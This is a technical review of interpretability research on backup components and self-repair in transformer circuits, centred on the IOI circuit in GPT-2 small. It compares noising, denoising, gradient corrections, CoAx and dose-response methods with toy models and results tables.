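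On the clean prompt, a and b are both 1, so y is 1. Either component alone is enough to bring y to its ceiling, which is called parallel redundancy.

In the second model, b is a dormant backup. Let x be 1 if the prompt contains what the model needs (such as the name "Mary") and 0 if it doesn't. Then

a = x

b = x × (1 − a)

y = a + b

On the clean prompt, a is 1, which keeps b at 0. If a researcher removes a, b rises to 1 and y doesn't change. On the corrupted prompt, there is nothing to copy, so a and b are both 0.

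The table gives the value of y in each test:

| Test | Parallel redundancy | Dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, remove a | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, remove b | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, restore a | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, restore b | 1 | 0 |

Noising, which removes one component at a time from the clean run, finds neither component in either model. Denoising, which copies a component's clean value into the corrupted run, finds both components when they are redundant. It misses the dormant backup, b, because b's clean value is 0 and copying in a 0 changes nothing.

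Attribution patching also gives every component a score of 0. In the redundant model, the output is at its ceiling, so the gradients are 0. In the dormant model, *a* scores 0 because *b* offsets small changes in it, and *b* scores 0 because it has the same value on both prompts. ACDC does slightly better because it keeps one of the two components. It discards whichever it tests first, which makes the other essential.

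Removing both components reveals the problem in either model, but a researcher who doesn't know where to look has to try many combinations. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three.

### Circuits as logic gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. An AND gate needs both inputs, and an OR gate needs only one. Heimersheim and Nanda described both of these structures, and the redundant toy model is an OR gate. An ADDER gate sums the separate contributions of its inputs.

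Chen and colleagues worked out which edges each type of patching can find, and which edges a circuit needs:

| Gate | Found by noising | Found by denoising | Needed for faithfulness | Needed for completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all edges | some or none | all edges | one edge |
| OR | some or none | all edges | one edge | all edges |
| ADDER | all edges | all edges | all edges | all edges |

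Completeness here means that removing the circuit breaks the behaviour. Cutting one edge disables an AND gate, but an OR gate keeps working until every edge is cut. The table also implies that better searching won't find the backups if the goal is the smallest faithful circuit, because such a circuit keeps only one edge of each OR gate and leaves out the others, which are the backup routes.

A proposed remedy is to run both noising and denoising and compare the edges they find. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two methods produce circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and these will be misclassified as AND edges.

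Chen and colleagues added this combination to ACDC, EAP and a mask-optimisation method, and tested all three on GPT-2 small. Removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges. The improvement was largest for EAP, which, by their analysis, finds no OR edges under noising. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds, as expected if the search no longer picks one redundant edge arbitrarily.

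In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This supports the idea that OR gates represent backup routes. But the combined circuits were no more faithful than ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical.

Dormant backups remain a problem for this approach because none of the three gates lets one component turn another off, as component a does to b in the second toy model. Real backups can work this way, since the IOI backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it.

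### Correcting the gradients

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) tried to make attribution patching more reliable while keeping it fast. In *AtP*, they found that it can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose that removing a head directly lowers the margin by 2, and a later layer responds by raising it by 1.8. The true effect is −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the response by 10%, the estimate is −2 + 1.98 = −0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

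Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. With L layers, the score is

score = 1/(L − 1) × sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|

In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that responds gives an estimate of 2 for the head. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is (2 + 0 + 10 × 0.02) / 11 = 0.2, so the head no longer looks irrelevant. The method requires one backward pass per layer.

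Kramár and colleagues found that two of the most serious misses GradDrop corrected were components with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. Self-repair would produce this pattern. But GradDrop helps find the component that the rest of the model compensates for, which is usually part of the main circuit. It can't find the dormant component in the toy model, because that component's value is 0 on both prompts whichever gradients GradDrop blocks.

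Self-repair can also happen inside a single attention head, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A head gives each position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Removing the first position's score moves its weight to the second position, which carries the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

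The gradient for the score at position j is

gradient = s(j) × sum over other positions k of [ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k)) ]

where s is the attention weight and g is how much the model's output would change per unit of weight at that position. Positions with the same value have the same g, so their terms cancel. If the third weight is 0.002 and the other two are 0.499 each, the gradient for the first score is 0.499 × 0.002 × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.001, although the first two positions together determine the output.

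Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), recalculates the softmax during the backward pass so that the weights are more equal. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, apart from a constant factor. This approximates the effect of lowering several scores at once. Edin and colleagues compare the problem to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Stopping one of two soldiers from firing doesn't save the prisoner, so stopping them one at a time would suggest that neither is responsible for the death.

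Like RelP, GIM also holds the normalisation divisor constant and halves the gradients of multiplied quantities. Edin and colleagues report that it had the best results on the circuit track of the MIB benchmark, but that track measures faithfulness, not completeness. GIM's new correction handles positions that replace each other within a head, so it doesn't directly address one head replacing another.

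Redundancy can also produce the opposite mismatch, where a component has a large gradient but ablating it does little damage. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained transformers with 20 components to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Gradient size predicted ablation damage fairly well on the reversal task (rank correlation 0.72) but poorly on sorting (0.27). Some components, mostly in early layers, had large gradients but seemed unimportant. Ablating one of them lowered sorting accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

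These components matter a lot when removed together, so single ablations may be more misleading than gradients, although Ye concludes that gradients overvalue the components. Ye also describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this overstates the effect of redundancy because it compares the joint drop with the average drop for one component rather than with the sum of the drops. Ye's gradients were measured with respect to the weights, so they differ from the estimates in attribution patching, and Ye did not test pretrained language models.

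### Measuring the interaction

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a more general account of why noising and denoising disagree. They show that

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is the part of a component's effect that depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. For either component in the redundant toy model, the equation is 0 = 1 + (−1), so the interaction is −1. A negative interaction like this is a sign of redundancy.

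They measured these quantities on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.58. Its interaction was −2.28, so its noising effect was 0.29, and it ranked twelfth by that measure. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

Ranking heads by denoising alone would instead miss most of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, which detect the repeated name. The corrupted sentences have no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads by itself does almost nothing. Noising ranked all nine of them in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one there.

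How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts and the model. In GPT-2 small, their correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted sentences only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when they used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, it was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interactions in 99 of 129 transformers compiled from written programs, so a search method can do well on compiled programs without accounting for interactions.

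The interaction doesn't reveal the dormant backup in the toy model, because its noising and denoising effects are both 0. Finding it requires a measure for pairs of components:

cross-interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing a − effect of removing b

This is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in both toy models. It also equals how much b's effect grows once a is gone, which is the definition of a backup.

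When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, the effects of some backup heads grew. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The effects of heads 10.6 and 11.9 grew by 0.10 and 0.07. But the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by 0.02 or less, although all three are on the original list of backups.

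Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their direct effect after the removal, so a head whose effect hadn't changed could also qualify. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measured changes in total effects. Their result is a reason to be cautious about treating the eight heads as the right answers when testing a search method.

The effect of removing a whole circuit can also be hard to interpret. Ablating only the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is present, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is absent. A search for backups therefore has to distinguish components that maintain the behaviour from those that only become more influential.

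### Removing the circuit and searching again

An obvious approach to finding backups is to delete the main circuit and run the same search on what is left. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. It removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. The second search found circuits with a faithfulness near 0 in every model.

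This is evidence against a small backup circuit that EAP-IG could find. The paper acknowledges that a backup might be spread over many more edges, or appear only with different prompts or a different measure of success. More generally, a search of the damaged model finds components that matter after the removal, but some of them may have mattered just as much before.

### CoAx: measuring growth

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Gong and colleagues, addresses this weakness with a method called CoAx. It measures the effect of removing each candidate twice, once with the primary set present and once with it already removed, and ranks the candidates by the difference. For a candidate u and a primary set S, the score is

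growth(u) = E(z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})) − E(z(∅) − z({u}))

where z(M) is the model's logits after the removal of the components in M, and E measures the size of a change in the logits. A component that matters equally in both states scores 0, however important it is.

E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities:

E(v) = sum over tokens i of p(i) × (v(i) − v̄)²

Here v(i) is the change in token i's logit, p(i) is its original probability and v̄ is the weighted average change. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and a removal raises the logit for "Mary" by 1 but doesn't change the one for "John". The average change is 0.9, so E is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If both logits rise by 1, the probabilities stay the same and E is 0. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so CoAx can also work on tasks without an obvious pair of right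 and wrong answers.

Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model. In their example, the two have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone, but only the backup takes over after the primary set is removed. No score calculated from these three measurements can tell them apart. The proof doesn't cover measurements that relate components to each other, such as how often they are active together.

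The other proposition states that the change in a candidate's effect between the two measurements equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed components. With three name movers removed, there are seven interactions: three with one name mover, three with two and one with all three. CoAx obtains the total without calculating each interaction, but the total can be small if large interactions cancel.

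GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Three of them, the name movers, form the primary set, which leaves 141 candidates. CoAx runs the prompts through the intact model, through the model without the name movers, and twice more for each candidate, which makes 2 × 141 + 2 = 284 evaluations, none of which need gradients. With 48 prompts on one GPU, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

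### Does CoAx find the IOI backups?

Gong and colleagues tested whether CoAx ranks the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 candidates. They used the ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. They also calculated the difference between the intact and damaged models for two gradient methods:

| Method | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
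|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each head | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

GradDrop was the best of the methods that searched only the intact model, and EAP-IG scored only 0.581. Searching the damaged model helped, but comparing the intact and damaged models helped much more. Most of the improvement comes from this comparison, not from how CoAx measures effects, since GradDrop did almost as well with the same comparison.

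CoAx's AUC stayed above 0.9 under several variations of the test. It was between 0.941 and 0.974 with four types of ablation, and 0.92 or 0.93 with two other sentence patterns. All eight backups are in the last three layers, but layer position alone doesn't explain the result, because the AUC was still 0.909 when CoAx ranked only the heads in those layers. When LayerNorm's divisors were held fixed, the AUC rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling can't account for most of that growth.

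CoAx was less accurate at the top of its ranking. Only four of the eight backups on the original list were among its first eight heads, and about six were among the first 20. Its average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.557, far better than GradDrop's 0.098 in the intact model. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gave better results, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction partly because division is unstable when the original effect is near 0.

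Some simpler measures that use knowledge of the task also did better. Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution to the margin grew gave an AUC of 0.971, but this measure has an advantage because it closely resembles how Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups. Ranking heads by how much they attended to the indirect object in the intact model gave 0.96, but a researcher has to know in advance that the backups copy that name. Ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlated with that of the name movers, also in the intact model, gave 0.93, close to CoAx.

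The labels come from an experiment that removed the name movers, so the test is partly circular. To check this, Gong and colleagues made a second list, without removing anything, of heads that attend to the indirect object and can copy names but contribute little to the answer in the intact model. They found five, three of which were on the original list. CoAx's AUC for these five was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing each head from the intact model.

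### Does it matter which heads are removed?

Removing any important heads might disturb the model enough to make the same backups look important. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in layer depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, CoAx's AUC for the backups averaged 0.40, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

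CoAx therefore depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage the removal does. It can tolerate an incomplete primary set, since removing just one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads did more harm. Adding one to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74.

### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

A head's effect can grow without helping to maintain the behaviour. In these experiments, removing the name movers lowered the intact model's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28. The direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers gradually, the backups' contribution to the repair also grew gradually.

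To test whether CoAx's first eight heads were responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed those eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The response of CoAx's heads therefore helps maintain the behaviour.

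However, this test doesn't show that CoAx chose the right heads. Freezing GradDrop's first eight heads lowered the margin by 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup. Many heads respond to the loss of the name movers, and stopping an important one from responding can lower the margin even if that head doesn't copy names.

### Completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding CoAx's heads makes a circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, and measured the circuit's incompleteness as the difference between the two changes in margin.

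| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| With the documented backups | 0.30 |
| With CoAx's first eight heads | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that matter most after the removal | 0.18 |

CoAx halved the incompleteness, and the heads it found did better than the documented backups. But choosing the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced incompleteness further. The incompleteness score covers only one removal, so a set of influential heads can produce the right total response through the wrong mechanism.

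A second test helps to distinguish the two. Gong and colleagues removed each selection together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The average difference in margin was 0.99 for CoAx's heads, 1.24 for random heads and 1.71 for the heads with the largest effects. CoAx's heads matched best, but not closely, since all three differences are large compared with the original margin of 2.57.

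### Other mechanisms and models

No other circuit has a comparable list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used a measure of repair to test CoAx more widely. They removed a primary set of heads, froze one remaining head at a time, and measured how much further the behaviour declined. They then compared this decline with CoAx's ranking on separate prompts. The tests covered four types of head in GPT-2 small, with three prompt patterns for each.

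The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The correlation was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. CoAx's scores therefore contain some information about which heads carry the repair but are a poor guide to the full ranking.

Gong and colleagues studied the copying of repeated sequences in the other eight models, which included Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set. In all eight models, removing this set together with ten heads that CoAx chose did more damage than removing it with ten random heads, by factors of 1.9 to 22.5.

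Other methods did about as well on this test. Averaged over the model families, the heads chosen by CoAx caused 6.7 times as much damage as random heads, and those chosen by GradDrop, which used only the intact model, caused 6.9 times as much. A method can score well by choosing important heads, whether or not they become more important after the removal. The test therefore shows that CoAx finds influential heads in newer models, but it is weak evidence that those heads are backups.

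CoAx also needs someone to supply the primary set. In the redundant toy model, noising gives both components a score of 0, so an ordinary search would find neither. Denoising would find both, and a researcher could then remove one and use CoAx to measure the other. In a new model, errors in choosing the primary set would carry over into the search for backups.

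## Do backup components switch on, or were they active all along?

Researchers explain self-repair in two ways. In the recruitment account, backup components are idle while the main circuit works and become active when it is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* takes this view and calls the IOI backups "dormant". Ahmad and colleagues defend the standing-opposition account, in which the components that seem to compensate are already active in the undamaged model. These components work against the main circuit and have less to oppose when it is removed.

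Whether backup components switch on or were active all along affects how researchers should search for them. Researchers may see no sign of an idle component's role until they remove the primary set. A component that already opposes the primary set has an effect in the undamaged model, so researchers might find it without removing anything.

### From deletion to dose

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component. That comparison can't show whether a backup responds to every slight weakening of the main circuit or only when the circuit is almost gone. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the primary set in steps.

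The models read a statement and answer "True" or "False". Each true statement has a false counterpart that differs only in the fact it asserts. For example, "The Louvre is in Paris" could be paired with "The Louvre is in Rome". The margin is the average logit across spellings of the right answer minus the average across spellings of the wrong answer. The experiments used 478 to 598 pairs per model, all of which the model had answered correctly.

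Let a(x) be a neuron's activation on a statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. Their midpoint and contrast are

m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

A dose λ sets the neuron's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so m is 3 and Δ is −4. On the true statement, a dose of +1 gives the normal activation of 5. A dose of 0 gives 3, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. A dose of −1 gives 1, the activation on the false statement.

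Replacing the activation with any value v also amounts to a dose:

λ = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal. On the false partner, Δ is +4 and the same ablation is a dose of +1.5, so "removing" the neuron strengthens its usual signal.

Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the reference set is balanced, but it can give a large dose to a pair with a small contrast (up to 5.1 in these experiments). Resample ablation gives a dose near +1 when the replacement comes from a statement with the same answer, and near −1 when it comes from one with the opposite answer. Uneven doses might explain some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda found, but nobody has tested this on ordinary text yet.

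### Measuring a component in the changed model

The next step is to measure what a later component contributes at each dose. Ahmad and colleagues use a nested intervention, which changes the later component inside a model whose primary set they have already changed:

1. Set the primary set to the chosen dose, run the statement and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement at the same dose and record the later component's activation.
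3. Run the original statement again at that dose, but give the later component the activation from step 2.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

The result, E, measures the component's total effect rather than its direct effect. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if the component works against that answer. For example, if the margin is 3.0 in step 1 and 3.4 in step 3, E is −0.4. The primary set has the same dose in both runs, so a shift it causes in both margins cancels out.

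Ahmad and colleagues claim that, for doses between −1 and +1, this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = baseline + slope × λ

A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the primary set's signal weakens. A component with a positive slope is called a relay. It passes the signal on, so its contribution falls when the signal weakens.

### How a switch would look different

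One counterweight is neuron 7,088 in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B. On true statements, its fitted baseline is −0.332 and its slope is −0.727. At the normal dose, the line gives −0.332 − 0.727 = −1.06, so the neuron lowers the margin by about 1. The table compares this line with two invented components that end at the same value:

| Dose | Gemma neuron (fitted line) | Idle at first, gradual response | Idle at first, switch |
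|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.06 | 0 | 0 |
| +½ | −0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| −½ | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The three components look identical when measured only at −1. The Gemma neuron differs from the others at +1, where it opposes the answer in the undamaged model. The switch's response has a different shape because it does nothing until the dose falls below 0.

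The component with the gradual response also has a negative slope, so it counts as a counterweight although it never opposes the answer. The dormant backup in the earlier toy model behaves the same way, because its output rises in proportion to the fall in the main component's output. A straight line is therefore evidence against a switch, but whether the component opposed the answer beforehand depends on its value at +1.

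### Results on the true-or-false task

Ahmad and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The primary set was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Reversing this set reduced the margin by 53% to 57%.

They chose the other components from the weights alone, before applying any dose. They listed the words that each candidate's output most promotes and most suppresses, and kept the candidates with words about truth or falsity on either list. For example, one Llama neuron promotes "truth" and another suppresses "lie" and "lying". Most of the candidates were neurons. The rest were single output channels of attention heads, or directions obtained by factorising the weights of a head or an MLP block.

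The selection included 81 components that come after the primary set and can respond to it. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had no detectable slope and six narrowly missed the threshold. Components qualified by their slope alone, so the count of 68 does not measure how linear the responses were.

Ahmad and colleagues tested how straight the lines were by fitting each one at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicting the results at +½ and −½. The predictions had an R² of 0.91 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen, 0.80 for Gemma and 0.65 for Mistral. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing each component's average.

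For each model they also give the line for one well-fitted counterweight. These are the values on true statements:

| Model | Normal signal (+1) | No signal (0) | Reversed signal (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | −1.06 | −0.33 | 0.40 |
| Mistral | −0.80 | −0.40 | about 0 |
| Qwen | −2.94 | −1.78 | −0.62 |

All four neurons still oppose the right answer when the signal is removed. They compensate by interfering less, as in anti-erasure, rather than taking over the function of the primary set. Two of them support the right answer once the signal is reversed, but the Qwen neuron does so only at doses well beyond −1.

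Most counterweights are also weak. The median slope for neurons, ignoring sign, was 0.029, while the models' average margins were about 4 to 9. A single neuron with a slope that small would repair very little, and the slopes alone don't show how much of the total repair the counterweights supply together.

The pattern also appeared in the base models, before they were trained to follow instructions. It appeared again when a learned change to the weights replaced the dose. Changes in normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, so LayerNorm rescaling is an unlikely explanation.

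### Predicting the slope from the weights

If the response is a fixed property of the network, the weights should show some sign of it. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the vector that the primary set writes to the residual stream and the vectors with which each later component reads the stream. They compared this with the similarity for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. More closely aligned components tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

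The alignment predicts how strongly a component responds but not in which direction, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about equally well with the component's effect in the undamaged model. This correlation is hard to avoid because that effect is the baseline plus the slope. The alignment is useful for choosing which components to test, but researchers still have to intervene on them to find out what they do.

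### How far the straight line can be trusted

The main experiments cover one task and one answer position. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may also hold only for components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth.

The line fits the responses only for doses between −1 and +1. At more extreme doses, the responses level off and the line overestimates them. This weakens the argument that ordinary ablations are simply points on the line, because many of them fall outside that range. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating name mover 9.6 gave a dose outside the range for 40% of prompt pairs.

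Even within the range, the responses are slightly curved. Interpolating between the measurements on either side of each test dose gave about a quarter of the squared error of a single straight line, and a quadratic curve did better still. The curvature barely changes the estimated slopes. The evidence therefore supports a smooth, nearly linear response rather than an exactly linear one.

A more serious problem is that Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to averages over hundreds of prompts. If a component switches on abruptly in every prompt, but at doses spread evenly between +1 and −1, its average response is still a straight line. The averages can therefore rule out a switch that happens at the same dose in every prompt, but not one whose threshold depends on the prompt.

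### How much opposition is there in an undamaged model?

The standing-opposition account requires models to contain components that work against the model's own answers. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports a great many of them. Oskin calculated how much each neuron and attention channel adds to the logit of the token the model predicts, then separated the positive contributions from the negative ones.

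Across 18 models, the negative contributions were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution. For example, if the net is 1, the negative contributions total 7 and the positive ones total 8. The abstract compares the negative contributions with those "carrying" the prediction, but only a comparison with the net makes sense, because negative contributions seven times as large as all the positive ones would make the total negative. In a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, the negative contributions were 20 times the net.

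Oskin thinks this opposition is mostly maintenance of the residual stream, not a rival circuit, and reports that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives. In the GPT-2-style model, keeping just eight neurons or attention channels at a position and setting all the others there to zero still produced the same token. Keeping eight random ones never did in 115 tests.

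This is useful evidence that opposition is common, but it doesn't show that the opposing components are counterweights. Oskin measured their contributions in the undamaged model, not how those contributions change when a particular circuit weakens. The measure also covers only the predicted token's logit. A component that lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount counts as opposition, even though it doesn't change the difference between them.

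The finding about linear functions fits the dose results better. If much of a layer's output is a fixed linear function of its input, weakening an earlier component changes that part of the output in proportion. Some of the gradual response could therefore come from a general property of transformer layers rather than from components that specialise in repair.

### The IOI backups, head by head

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the primary set and paired each sentence with a version that had the two names swapped. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, so they could respond. Seven of them had reliable slopes and nearly linear responses, and all seven slopes were negative.

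Vaidyanathan and colleagues independently measured how the effects of these heads change when all three name movers are removed. Their results can be compared with the slopes for the head that suppresses copying, 10.7, and the six original backups in later layers:

| Head | Original role | Slope | Change in effect after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | +0.60 |
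| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | 0.02 or less |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 (not reliable) | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 (not reliable) | 0.02 or less |

The two studies used different prompts and interventions, but the same three heads responded most in both, in the same rank order, and heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly responded in either.

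Standing opposition describes heads 10.7 and 11.2 well. Head 10.7 lowered the margin by 1.25 in the undamaged model and raised it by 0.27 after the removal, and head 11.2's effect also changed from negative to positive. Head 10.2 fits the recruitment account better, because its effect was small but already positive before the removal.

Heads 9.0 and 9.7, the other two original backups, fit neither account. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before the third, 10.0, so they receive no output from any of the three. Removing the name movers therefore can't change what heads 9.0 and 9.7 write to the residual stream. At most, it can change how much that output affects the model's prediction, through normalisation or later components.

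The straight-line pattern did not hold for the second negative name mover, 11.10, whose response first fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues traced this to head 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the name movers' signal. When they fixed 10.7 at its reversed value, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, so one negative name mover can hide another's response.

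The count of seven out of ten depends on the doses and reference used. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the normal dose, two of the heads no longer qualified. One head in layer 8 did qualify, although it comes before the name movers and can't respond to them. With a different reference, all ten later heads qualified.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

*Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the eight original backups, as a group, were already supporting the right answer rather than opposing it while the name movers were intact. Their direct contribution was +0.57, about a third of the +1.68 they made without the name movers. It also rose gradually as the name movers were weakened, as a negative slope would predict.

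The measurements in the two accounts therefore agree more than the wording suggests. In both, the contribution of some heads rises as the name movers weaken. "Dormant" is misleading for a group that already contributes +0.57 before the name movers weaken, and "opposition" is misleading for a head such as 10.2. The original list of backups includes heads that stop opposing the answer, heads that support it more strongly and heads that hardly change.

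Part of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study measures. The figures of +0.57 and +1.68 are direct contributions, whereas the slopes are based on total effects. A head that writes "Mary" to the residual stream can also make a negative name mover suppress "Mary" more strongly, so the first head's direct contribution may be clearly positive while its total effect is close to zero.

The accounts conflict over whether one mechanism explains all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues argue that one does, but they say that a component would count against their view if it barely responded to small changes in the primary set and became active only under ablation. Their results don't rule out such a component elsewhere.

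A decisive experiment would lower the signal of all three name movers in small steps from +1 and measure each later backup's direct contribution and total effect on each prompt separately. A head that starts below zero and rises immediately would support standing opposition. One that starts at or above zero and rises immediately would be a gradual backup, which is compatible with both accounts. A head that stays flat until the signal falls below some level would be a real switch. Measuring prompts separately would reveal the switch even if that level varied between prompts.

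## Can labels point to the backup circuit?

Removing the main circuit is the most direct way to find its backups, but it requires a new search for every behaviour, whereas the same labels can be reused for many behaviours. If backups do the same job as the main circuit, their labels should resemble its label, so a researcher could list likely backups before removing anything.

### Matching labels on the IOI heads

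The simplest way to search for backups is to look for other components with the same labels as those in the main circuit. In the IOI circuit, the three name movers could share the label "attends to the indirect object and copies it". Going by Wang and colleagues' description of how the eight documented backups behave before the name movers are removed, heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 would match. The other four attend to "John" at least as much as to the indirect object, "Mary". A looser label such as "copies names" might match three of these four, but it would probably also match heads that aren't backups.

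The backup heads that match the strict label are also the less useful half. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, the effects of these four heads hardly changed after the removal. The two backups whose effects grew most, 11.2 and 10.2, don't match the label. The effect of negative name mover 10.7 changed even more, and its label would be close to the opposite of "name mover". A component can help after a removal because it normally does something different from the main circuit.

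These matches rely on descriptions that people wrote. Haklay and colleagues left the backup heads out of their test of an AI agent, so the test doesn't show how a language model would label those heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* includes a check that is close to label matching but uses measurements instead of words. Gong and colleagues chose their second list of five heads by what the heads attend to and can copy in the undamaged model. Two of the five, heads 11.1 and 11.6, aren't documented backups, but the original list may have missed them. After the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of the five heads rose by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for similar heads in the same layers. Those figures describe the five as a group, so they don't show whether 11.1 and 11.6 are backups.

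### What activity on the task can't reveal

Better labels would not remove the problem entirely. The proof in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup can look like an irrelevant component uses a model of this form:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here q is 1 when the main circuit is present and 0 when it isn't, b is the backup's activation, and w is the push towards the right answer. Suppose w adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and b is 1 on every IOI prompt. A third component, n, is also 1 on every prompt but has no connection to the output.

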